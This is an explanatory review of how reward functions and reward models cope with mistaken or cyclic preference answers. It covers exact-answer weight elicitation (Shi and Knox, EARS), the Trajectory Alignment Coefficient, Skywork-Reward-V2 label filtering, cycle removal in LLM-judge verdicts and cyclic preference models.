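Other approaches don't ask the person again. *The transitive core* (Nishimura, 2018) proposes conditions for inferring someone's true preferences when mistakes have made their choices inconsistent, and proves that only one rule meets them all. Unlike niplav's repairs, this rule gives a single result. But that result is justified only if the conditions are, and the rule assumes that the inconsistencies come from mistakes.

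Another idea from the forum debate is to train two agents against each other. Each proposes an action, and the person's comparison determines which one gains and which one loses. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal amounts, the best strategy is to propose each a third of the time, as in rock–paper–scissors. An option that loses to all three is never worth proposing, so the agents avoid clearly bad actions without anyone having to invent a ranking of A, B and C. The drawback is that chance decides among the three, which may be acceptable for choosing ice cream but probably not for choosing a lockdown policy.

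## Two 2026 methods that treat a designer's answers as exact

A single comparison can expose a serious mistake in a hand-written reward function. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one where the car never leaves its parking space. Hardly anyone would prefer the crash, but seven of the nine published reward functions for self-driving cars that they could test this way gave it a higher return.

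The mistake is easy to make. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives a simplified example in which a car earns one point for each stretch of road and loses one point for a crash. A car that drives four stretches and then crashes scores three points, while a parked car scores zero. The crash penalty would have to exceed four points for the parked car to score higher, and it would have to be larger still on a longer trip.

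The other two reward functions put the crash below staying parked but still tolerated far too much risk. One of them, for crossing junctions with a poor view, gives 1 point for reaching the far side and takes off 10 for a collision. Apart from a small penalty for time, a car that crashes once for every ten successful crossings breaks even with a car that never sets off. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for all nine functions. None required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

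All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They trained a car, watched it drive and adjusted the reward weights until it drove well enough. A designer could instead start from the comparisons, because each obvious preference limits what the weights can be. Suppose a successful trip is worth 10 points and staying parked is worth 0. A designer who would rather the car stay parked than take a trip with a 10% chance of crashing must subtract more than 90 points for a crash, because at exactly 90 the trip is also worth 0 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0).

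Two methods from 2026, both with Knox as a co-author, build the whole reward function from answers like this. Shi and Knox's method treats every answer as exact. The other, EARS, can either treat the answers as exact or fit a Bradley–Terry model to them.

### Cutting through the middle

Some of the measurements that Shi and Knox derive from a designer's aims overlap, so software picks the cheapest set that covers the rest. The software can leave out a measurement if the set covers all of its causes. For instance, if speed and road surface were the only causes of passengers' discomfort, the software could pick those two instead. This seems to conflict with the driving paper's advice to reward outcomes, not ways of achieving them.

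The remaining task is to find the weights. The software makes up both trajectories in each question, so it can ask the designer about any trade-off. It chooses each question to cut through the centre of the feasible region, so that either answer removes a large part of it.

The epidemic software from the lockdown example needs only two weights, so each possible pair can be shown as a point in a square. The weight on critical cases runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, and the weight on weeks of lockdown runs from 0 to 1 up the side. Points on the same straight line from the bottom-left corner have the same ratio of weights and lead to the same decisions, so each question amounts to drawing one of these lines.

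The line through the centre of the square is the diagonal, where 100 cases are as bad as one week of lockdown, so the software asks whether the designer would rather have 100 more cases or one more week. If the designer chooses the extra week, 100 cases must be worse than one week, and the software discards the triangle above the diagonal. On the line through the middle of the remaining triangle, 100 cases are as bad as two weeks, so the next question is about 100 cases or two weeks. If the designer considers 100 cases as bad as three weeks, five correct answers narrow the range to between 2.67 and 3.2 weeks.

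In general, the number of questions is at most proportional to n log κ, written O(n log κ), with κ = nR/ε. Here n is the number of weights, R is the size of the box that initially contains them, and ε is the error the designer will accept. The logarithm appears because each question removes a large share of the region, so ten times the precision requires only a fixed number of extra questions per weight. For a box of size 1 and an accepted error of 0.01, n × log₂ κ is about 25 with three weights and about 100 with ten. The true numbers could be several times higher or lower because the formula leaves out a constant factor.

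The guarantee is also about the region's volume, which can become tiny while one weight remains unknown. With three or more weights, many different cuts pass through the same centre, and Shi and Knox don't specify which one to use. If the software kept asking about cases and lockdown, the region would shrink with every answer, but the designer would learn nothing about a third weight, such as the cost of treatment. The software therefore needs to cut the region across its longest dimension. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it is unclear how many questions a real designer would need to answer.

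### No conflicts, even with wrong answers

Shi and Knox say their method is, to their knowledge, the first reward-design method with a "deterministically conflict-free feasible weight region". They consider it an advantage that the designer never needs a procedure for resolving conflicts.

The claim is correct, but it doesn't establish whether the answers are right. As with Nguyen and colleagues' method, some weights remain whichever answer the designer gives, so a designer could toss a coin for every question and still end up with a small region and no conflicts.

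Suppose the designer who considers 100 cases as bad as three weeks of lockdown misreads question 2 and answers every other question correctly. For each question, the table shows how many weeks of lockdown the software compares with 100 cases, and how many weeks could still be as bad as 100 cases after the designer's answer.

| Question | Weeks compared, no mistakes | Range left | Weeks compared, slip on question 2 | Range left |
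|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | more than 1 | 1 | more than 1 |
| 2 | 2 | more than 2 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 to 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 to 2 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 to 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 to 2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.67 to 3.2 | 1.78 | 1.78 to 2 |

After the slip, the range narrows towards two weeks. Later correct answers can't recover the true value of three, because the software asks only about trade-offs inside the remaining range. The learned weights therefore favour a plan with 500 cases and three weeks of lockdown over one with 300 cases and eight weeks, although the designer would choose the second.

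A Bradley–Terry fit to the same five answers, including the wrong one, doesn't rule out the true value or any other value above two weeks, so later answers can correct the error. The estimate depends heavily on β. If a week counts as one point, the best estimate is 3.0 weeks with β = 1, which is almost exactly right, partly by luck, and 2.1 weeks with β = 3.

A missing feature, such as the point at which hospitals fill up, can go unnoticed in the same way, because Shi and Knox's method would still produce a single weight on cases. A mistake about a feature's direction can also go unnoticed. By default the method allows no negative weights, so a feature that the designer wrongly believes to be desirable gets a weight near zero. Under Knox's own outline of reward design, designers should return to an earlier step whenever they learn something new. A conflict would be a good reason to reconsider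 the features, but this method never produces one.

A subtler clue is that, after the slip on question 2, the designer's next three answers all pushed the estimate towards the same limit. Three such answers prove little, but if the true weights were equally likely to be on either side of each cut, ten in a row would push the same way only about once in 500 times. Software could check for such runs without asking more questions, although the pattern would be harder to spot with many weights.

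### What redundant questions cost

Only a redundant question, one whose answer is the same under every remaining pair of weights, can reveal the slip. The lockdown in the question must also be longer than the learned range, which is now below two weeks, and shorter than the true value of three weeks. If the choice were between 100 cases and 2.5 weeks of lockdown, the designer would choose the lockdown, but the software would have predicted the cases. If the lockdown were four weeks, the designer would choose the cases, as predicted, and the slip would remain hidden.

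The simplest solution is to ask the designer every question twice. With 25 questions and a 5% chance of error on each, there is a 72% chance of at least one mistake. Repeating all 25 would produce two or three disagreements for the designer to review, and leave a 6% chance that the designer had made the same mistake twice on at least one question. These figures assume that the errors are independent. A designer who misunderstands a question, or remembers the earlier answer and repeats it, could make the same mistake twice much more often.

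Checking only the answers that form the edges of the final region takes fewer questions. If the true weights lie outside the region, at least one of those answers must be wrong. With two weights there are two edges, so two questions are enough, however many the designer has already answered. With more weights, there are at least as many edges as weights.

Repeating the edge questions exactly would cause false alarms, because after a run of correct answers the edges lie close to the designer's true values. At 2.67 and 3.2 weeks, the designer is choosing between nearly equal plans. If a week counts as one point and β = 3, the designer has about an even chance of contradicting at least one of two correct answers. Asking about two weeks and four weeks instead lowers the risk to about 9%. After the slip on question 2, a question about 2.5 weeks would reveal the mistake 82% of the time. Errors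 smaller than the margin can go unnoticed, but they also matter less.

Redundant questions can also test the features if they present the same trade-off at a different level. In a model with one weight for cases, a rise from 200 to 400 cases produces the same cut as a rise from 400 to 600. If the designer answers differently for the two, the model may need another feature. Shi and Knox's software could easily generate such questions because it makes up the trajectories itself, and the cut depends only on the difference between them.

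When a redundant question produces a conflict, a linear program can isolate the answers responsible, and the designer can revise them. This brings back the conflict resolution that Shi and Knox hoped to avoid, but asking a few extra questions seems worthwhile to find an error that would otherwise be permanent.

### EARS and its imagined trajectories

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification) to turn Gemini 3's comparisons into a reward function for giving insulin. They designed the method for tasks in which trial runs are slow, expensive or dangerous. The designer can obtain a complete reward function before the agent takes any action.

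The method begins with a conversation between two copies of a language model, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator. Following a fixed series of prompts, they list objectives, drop those that the available data can't measure, and write each of the rest as a short computer function, called a feature. For a pandemic, the features might be the share of people in critical condition, the severity of the restrictions and the capacity of the hospitals. The language model also guesses the lowest and highest total each feature could reach over a run.

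The software then picks a random value for each feature within its range. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the result an imagined trajectory, although it lists only feature totals, not the events that produced them. The two trajectories in a question differ in at most two features, which the researchers expect to make them easier to compare. From many random pairs, the software picks the pair on which the candidate reward functions disagree most.

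EARS can learn the weights in two ways. One is the usual Bradley–Terry fit. The other treats the answers as exact and uses a linear program to find weights w that satisfy

w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) ≥ ε, if trajectory 1 is better

w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) ≤ −ε, if trajectory 2 is better

w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) = 0, if they are equally good

Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the lists of feature totals, and ε is a small number (0.0001 in the experiments) that prevents the better trajectory from tying with the other. The paper prints ε instead of −ε in the middle line, which must be a misprint because it would let trajectory 1 score slightly higher when trajectory 2 is better.

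In this version, the software chooses the next question by calculating the smallest and largest values of w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) among all the weights that fit the answers so far. If the two values have opposite signs, some of these weights favour the first trajectory and others favour the second, so the pair is worth asking about. If they have the same sign, the earlier answers already determine which trajectory is preferred. Like Shi and Knox's software, this one therefore avoids redundant questions but has difficulty detecting mistakes.

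The one exception is when every pair in a random batch is settled, because the software then presents one of them to the designer anyway. The answer may contradict earlier ones, leaving the linear program without a solution. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe no rule for this case. The standard solver they use would report that the constraints are impossible to satisfy and would return no weights. That report may be the only sign of a mistake, and a designer could respond to it by reviewing the conflicting answers. Discarding the latest answer would hide the problem again.

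If the designer says that 100 cases and 2.9 weeks of lockdown are equally bad, most people would take this to mean "about equally". The linear program imposes an exact equality, which rules out the true value of three weeks. With only two features, this one answer permanently fixes the ratio of their weights and makes every other question redundant. It would be safer to allow a small difference in reward between options judged equally good.

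### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare a learned reward function's ranking with the true one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced this score in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* to compare a reward function with a person's preferences. An earlier method by Knox and MacGlashan could detect a mismatch between the two but not measure its size.

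The coefficient is a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The score is 1 if the two agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Without ties, it is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree.

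Muslimani and colleagues give an example with four options for a car. A successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. The fourth is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, for an average return of 4. Most people would rather stay parked than take the gamble, but the reward function ranks the gamble higher. The other five pairs are in the right order, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

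The coefficient counts every pair equally, so it can be high even when a mistake affecting only a few pairs is dangerous. In the example, the one pair in the wrong order would send the car out with a 10% chance of crashing.

A low score doesn't always mean that the reward function is flawed. Muslimani and colleagues assume that the person's preferences contain no cycles, and warn that the coefficient may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. If three preferences form a cycle, every strict ranking gets at least one of them wrong and can score at most 0.33.

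The designer's two original answers about lockdowns, which conflict without forming a cycle, are a harder case. Weights that satisfy one answer and violate the other score 0. The Boltzmann compromise of 2.5 weeks violates both and scores −1. The coefficient thus favours keeping one answer over compromising, but it can't show which answer to keep.

Even so, the score seems to help people who design reward functions. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small game. The practitioners were given a ranking of 12 sample runs that stood in for an expert's preferences. They picked the reward function that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. In this game, scores based on 12 runs also correlated fairly closely with scores based on 1,200 (0.83).

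Writing a reward function is harder than choosing one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights for Lunar Lander to match an expert's preferences. Everyone could see the return their weights gave each run in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the averages are imprecise with so few people. Even with the coefficient, people still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

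### Counting wrong answers instead of modelling them

Muslimani and colleagues also used the coefficient to train reward functions automatically. Their loss function, Soft-TAC, is

loss = 1 − average of [ y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂)) ]

where G₁ and G₂ are the predicted returns of the two trajectories. The label y is 1 if the person preferred trajectory 1 and −1 if they preferred trajectory 2. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and α controls how sharply it does so. In the average, a single answer can therefore contribute no more than 2, however badly it fits, unlike in the Bradley–Terry loss.

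When α is very large, the loss counts the answers that don't match the reward function. Muslimani and colleagues prove that random errors then don't change which reward function is best, as long as people answer each question correctly more than half the time. With enough answers, a reward function that agrees with the majority on every question has the fewest mismatches. The errors need not follow the Boltzmann distribution and can be more common on some pairs than on others.

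This approach falls between assuming Boltzmann error and treating each answer as exact. It needs no β, and one wrong answer can't rule out the right weights. But the proof also assumes that some reward function of the allowed form fits all the correct answers, so it doesn't cover a missing feature. And it doesn't cover mistakes that people make more than half the time, such as always overlooking a toll. With only a few answers, the majority on any question may still be wrong. On three simulated tasks, reward functions trained with Soft-TAC did at least as well as those trained with the usual loss.

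### Exact answers against noisy ones

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three simulators, for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and highway traffic, with two true reward functions for each. In one set of experiments, they generated answers from the true reward function, giving the linear program 1,000 without errors and the Bradley–Terry fit 2,000 with random errors. They set the error rate so that, across pairs of sample runs, the answers would favor the better run 90% of the time on average.

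When the goal was to maximise the average speed of traffic, both versions scored 0.90, with a standard error of 0.09 over three runs, but the linear program used half as many answers. The two versions received different answers, each of the kind that the version assumes. The comparison therefore shows that errors can make answers less informative, but not whether treating answers as exact works better when a person supplies them.

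A fairer test would give both versions the same noisy answers. If one answer in ten were wrong, the first 20 would all be correct 12% of the time, and the first 50 only 0.5% of the time. The linear program would almost certainly exclude the true weights early on. The harm would depend on how far the wrong cuts were from the true weights, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not measure.

The scores depended heavily on the choice of features. With 2,000 noisy answers and the features Gemini proposed, EARS scored 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin goals. With the simulator's 96 raw measurements instead, it scored 0.44 and 0.07. The researchers suggest that EARS used too many questions on measurements unrelated to either goal. A designer who worries about errors in the answers may therefore gain more from a short, relevant list of features.

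This part was easier in the experiments than it would be with a person. The true reward functions score real steps in a simulator and can't score lists of totals, so the researchers first fitted a substitute that judged imagined trajectories by the proposed features. This simulated designer could not detect anything important missing from the list. A real designer might care about school closures, and if no feature measured them, would have to guess at them when comparing two lists of totals.

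In the other set of experiments, Gemini 3 labelled the pairs according to a written description of the goal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that it makes sense to treat a language model's answers as exact, because the Bradley–Terry model describes human error. They asked Gemini about each pair three times and took the majority answer, which removes some random errors but not systematic ones. With a less detailed description, like one a careful person might write, comparisons still raised the score for minimising the diabetic patient's health risks from 0.27 to 0.85, but the score for one of the pandemic goals rose only from 0.68 to 0.74.

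No human labelled preferences in these experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave that to future work, and ask whether people can reason about imagined trajectories that could never happen. Because the software picks each feature's value separately, a question might combine very few critical cases with overflowing hospitals. A designer might assume another disease had filled the beds, and so answer a different question from the one the software recorded. Repeating some of the trade-offs with more plausible totals would show how often this happens.

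## Removing inconsistent labels by machine when training language models

A designer can recheck 25 answers in an afternoon, but reward models for chatbots learn from far more comparisons, and usually nobody can ask the original labellers to recheck them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) draws on 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public datasets. People labelled fewer than a million of them, and software, often a language model, labelled the rest. The human labels came from many people with different tastes, none of whom had the authority to decide what the model should reward.

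Hiring people to check everything wasn't realistic either. The project's annotators, fewer than 20 people, made 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week at 10 to 70 cents each. At those rates, 40 million judgements would take more than 250 years and cost at least $4 million.

### People check some labels, software checks the rest

The Skywork researchers began with a stage that involved people and covered about a million comparisons. After checking a first batch of labels, they repeated these steps eight times:

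1. A reward model trains on labels from language models, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The researchers then test it on labels that people have checked.
2. For each checked label that the reward model gets wrong, the software fetches eight similar comparisons from the unchecked pool. If the reward model gives the correct label a 60% chance, the software fetches four, and at 90% only one.
3. Several language models label the fetched comparisons and vote. Their instructions include similar examples that people have already checked.
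4. People check more labels, which join the trusted set.

Before annotators chose the better answer in each comparison, a language model described the task, what a good answer would need and how to judge it. The annotators had to look up facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision. They discarded comparisons when they couldn't tell which answer was better.

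In the second stage, software checked the remaining tens of millions of labels without human help, using the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-checked labels. If the best reward model gave the original label a probability above 50%, the label stayed. Otherwise, language models judged the comparison again. In a further check, a label passed if it matched the judgment of the gold reward model and that of either the best reward model or the language models.

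Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept 26 million comparisons and discarded 14 million. They also tried reversing discarded labels and putting them back. Across seven benchmarks, their largest reward model averaged 85.8 without the reversed labels and 88.6 with them. The best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. They caution that they did not verify the reversed labels in detail.

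The gold reward model gives each answer a single score, so at least one label in any cycle must fail the check, even though the software doesn't search for cycles. The scores determine which labels fail, and nobody learns why the original annotator chose those labels.

### What the human checks added

Extra data helped only after it was checked. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million comparisons with their original labels did not improve on the starting reward model. A set of 290,000 curated comparisons was enough to beat the best earlier open model.

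In a test of a single round, filtering the labels with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone. The researchers also varied what the human annotators had to work with:

| What annotators could use | Average score of the reward model |
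|---|---|
| No further checking | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also the description and judging guideline | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Each group of labels came from a different sample of comparisons, and this alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain is too small to mean much, but the last is large enough to be meaningful. Looking at the same two answers again seems to help little unless the person also gets new information or a clearer question. The same may well be true when a designer reviews a conflict.

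Language models given retrieved examples matched 93% of the human-checked labels on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people working without language models. This result is harder to interpret because people had produced the human-checked labels with help from language models, so the test favours methods that also use them.

The guidelines also limit what the labels can represent. Annotators applied criteria written for each comparison instead of their own, and prioritized objective, uncontroversial questions. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences. Their results are strong evidence that checking facts and code improves a reward model, but weaker evidence about conflicts of taste.

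### Removing the fewest verdicts

Software can also look for contradictions directly. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this while a chatbot is training. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, and a language-model judge compares every pair. With four answers per prompt, the verdicts contained a cycle for 5% of prompts when the judge was GPT-5.2 and 8% when it was DeepSeek-V3.2.

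The method draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, with no arrow for a tie. It then removes arrows until no cycle is left, trying to remove as few as possible. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, rescaled within the group.

Suppose the judge prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D, C to D, and D to A. These verdicts contain three cycles: A–B–D, A–C–D and A–B–C–D. Only "D over A" belongs to all three, so removing it breaks them all.

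| Answer | Wins minus losses, all verdicts | Without "D over A" |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 |
| B | +1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −2 |

With all six verdicts, A ties with B, and C ties with D. A Bradley–Terry fit would give the same ties because it depends only on the number of wins. Removing one verdict produces a clear order.

Finding the smallest set of arrows to remove is slow when there are many answers, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues use a shortcut. It puts unbeaten answers first and answers without a win last. If there are neither, it picks the answer with the best balance of wins and losses. In the example, A and B tie for the best balance. Picking A removes only "D over A", but picking B removes two verdicts and gives B the highest reward. With four answers, a program could avoid this by trying all 24 orders.

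Even an exact search often can't find the mistake. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and the judge gets one of the six comparisons wrong.

| Comparison with the wrong verdict | Is there a cycle? | Does removing the fewest verdicts find the error? |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C or C–D | No | No |
| A–C or B–D | Yes | Only by luck, since removing any of three verdicts would do |
| A–D | Yes | Yes |

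The method reliably finds the error only when the judge has confused the best answer with the worst. If errors follow the Boltzmann model, this is the least likely mistake, and judges generally more often confuse answers that are adjacent in the ranking, which causes no cycle.

More answers make the method more accurate. In simulations with 8 to 12 answers, about 85% of the verdicts it removed were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But the simulations assumed that the judge was equally likely to err on every pair, which made glaring errors much more common than they would be under the Boltzmann model.

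### Small gains on benchmarks

To test the method, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter chatbot on 1,000 prompts and compared several ways of turning a judge's verdicts into rewards. The scores below are percentages on Arena-Hard, averaged over five training runs.

| Treatment of the verdicts | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 |
| Reverse a random verdict in each cycle | 51.0 |
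| Bradley–Terry fit | 51.5 |
| Count wins and ignore cycles | 51.6 |
| Remove a random verdict from each cycle | 51.6 |
| Least-squares ranking | 52.5 |
| Remove approximately the fewest verdicts | 52.9 |

Scores varied by about one point from run to run. The last method and simply counting wins differed by 1.3 points, and by a standard t-test a gap like that would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The gap between the last method and the least-squares ranking is smaller. The last method did better on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, where it scored 8.06 on the first turn, compared with 7.58 for counting wins.

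Letting the judge call a tie may be almost as useful. Instructing it to do so whenever it was in doubt cut cycles from 6.7% of prompts to 2.3%. The chatbot trained by counting wins scored 51.6 on Arena-Hard, up from 50.6 with more decisive instructions, though this difference could also be luck.

Removing contradictory labels can make a judge much more consistent with little gain in accuracy. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller judge on a large language model's verdicts, after dropping the roughly 20% that didn't fit a consistent order. The share of answers in cycles fell from 64% to 51%, but agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Dropping a random 20% of the verdicts left cycles about as common as before, so the method did remove labels that cause cycles, but most of those labels weren't the reason the judge disagreed with people.

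These cycle rates are so high partly because Yu and colleagues tested seven answers per question and counted some patterns that include ties. If A beats B but both tie with C, they count all three answers as inconsistent. A judge who can't notice small differences could easily produce this pattern without making a mistake.

### A cycle may not be an error

Liu, Zhang and colleagues assume that cycles come mainly from random errors. They acknowledge that a judge who weighs several qualities may produce a genuine cycle, and that their method could then remove valid verdicts. Suppose the prompt asks about a medicine, D is the only answer that mentions a dangerous interaction, and the judge notices this only when comparing D with A. The method then removes the only verdict that accounted for the danger. A designer who read A and D side by side could keep that verdict and correct the others.

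The method also misses consistent mistakes, such as a judge always preferring the longer answer.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) proposes pooling the verdicts of several weak judges before removing cycles. Its proof assumes that each judge's verdicts are a randomly distorted copy of one true order. If so, pooling should cancel some errors. But if the judges apply different standards, pooling can create cycles that were not in any single judge's verdicts.

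*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Condorcet paradox, a classic problem in voting theory. Suppose 100 annotators rank three replies to someone who has just lost a job. One gives facts about unemployment benefits, one offers sympathy and one sets out a plan.

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
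|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Facts | Sympathy | Plan |
| 30 | Sympathy | Plan | Facts |
| 30 | Plan | Facts | Sympathy |

The annotators prefer facts to sympathy by 70 to 30, sympathy to the plan by 70 to 30, and the plan to facts by 60 to 40. These majorities form a cycle even though each annotator's ranking is consistent, so asking the annotators to correct their answers would not remove it.

Liu, Long and colleagues found by simulation that majority preferences form a cycle in about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three answers. They also proved that when at least three people rank the answers, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. They conclude that reward models can't fully represent human preferences.

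The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because a single cycle among thousands of answers satisfies it, and a reward model could still rank nearly all the other pairs correctly. In the more general of the paper's two models of how people rank answers, the chance that a random person ranks one answer above another follows the Bradley–Terry formula. So if the answers differ in popularity, the cycles come from asking too few people and would disappear if enough people ranked the same answers. The three groups of annotators are a more serious problem, because surveying more people in the same proportions would only confirm the cycle.

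### Giving cycles a place in the model

Some preference models can represent a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a cyclic part to the usual difference in reward:

score(i over j) = [r(i) − r(j)] + vᵢᵀ W vⱼ

The logistic function turns this score into the probability of preferring answer i to answer j. The first part of the score ranks the answers. The second part represents each answer by a list of numbers, v, and uses a matrix W that makes the result change sign when i and j are swapped.

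In the simplest version, v is a point on a circle, and the second, cyclic part is the sine of the angle from one answer's point to the other's, multiplied by a strength that depends on the prompt. If three answers sit 120 degrees apart and the strength is 0.8, the cyclic part is 0.8 × sin 120° = 0.69. Even if their rewards are equal, each answer then beats the next 67% of the time, and the third beats the first equally often.

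An earlier method, the General Preference Model, uses only the cyclic part. On a circle, an answer beats only those within the half-circle ahead of it, so no fourth answer can beat all three answers in a cycle. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle that no other answer can beat in full. Their model solves this by giving the overall winner a high enough reward in the ranked part.

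In tests on artificial data with built-in cycles, the combined model learned faster than the General Preference Model and ended up more accurate. The gains on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests whether a model can pick the one good answer out of four, were small:

| Model trained | Bradley–Terry | Best purely cyclic version | Ranked and cyclic parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
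| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

This benchmark provides little evidence about cycles, because its questions have right or wrong answers. Huang and colleagues point to better results in its "Ties" category, where several answers are equally good. With the larger model, the score there rose from 73.53% to 74.51%, which corresponds to an increase from 75 to 76 correct answers out of 102.

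A chatbot trained with their preference model scored 46.8% on Arena-Hard, against 40.9% for one trained with a Bradley–Terry model. But they also changed the training algorithm. In the first of three rounds, the new algorithm gave the ranked part a weight of 2 and the cyclic part a weight of 0, and by the third round the weights were still 1.58 and 0.42. The improvement is therefore not good evidence that representing cycles helps.

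### One cycle, three treatments

The annotators' cycle about the lost job leads to different chatbots depending on how the developers treat it.

| Treatment | Result | What the chatbot learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit | Facts slightly ahead of sympathy, and sympathy slightly ahead of the plan | Facts, if training pushes hard enough |
| Remove the weakest majority | Facts, then sympathy, then the plan | Facts |
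| Keep the cycle | All three majorities remain | Facts 40% of the time, the plan 40%, sympathy 20% |

The last row comes from Nash learning, in which two copies of a chatbot compete like the two agents in the forum proposal. Because the majorities are unequal, the replies have unequal shares in the mixture. No single reply beats this mixture more than half the time.

A Bradley–Terry fit puts the rewards close together, as it did for the commuter's cycle. A designer who saw how the annotators had split might decide that the right reply depends on the user. The reward model's input would then need to include whether the user had asked for comfort or practical help.

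Removing the weakest majority assumes that the 60 people who preferred the plan to the facts were mistaken. The designer could look at that comparison and see that people were judging by different criteria. If the company wants its chatbot to be practical above all, the designer can state this in the guidelines and have the replies labelled again. The plan might then come first instead of last.

If the designer keeps the cycle, every judgement is retained, but the chatbot could give the same user sympathy on Monday and a list of benefits on Tuesday. The designer would have to decide whether that is acceptable or whether the chatbot should ask what kind of help the person wants.

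No designer could answer such questions about every cycle in millions of comparisons, but one decision can cover many cycles. The Skywork software already uses each human-checked label to guide judgements about similar comparisons, and it could use a designer's decision about a type of conflict in the same way. Some early evidence supports this. Liu, Zeng and colleagues mention that when they mixed comparisons with opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn superficial features such as formatting. Writing down the criterion behind each comparison helped to avoid this and also made the language models' labels more accurate. The researchers left these results out of the main paper because they hadn't studied them enough.
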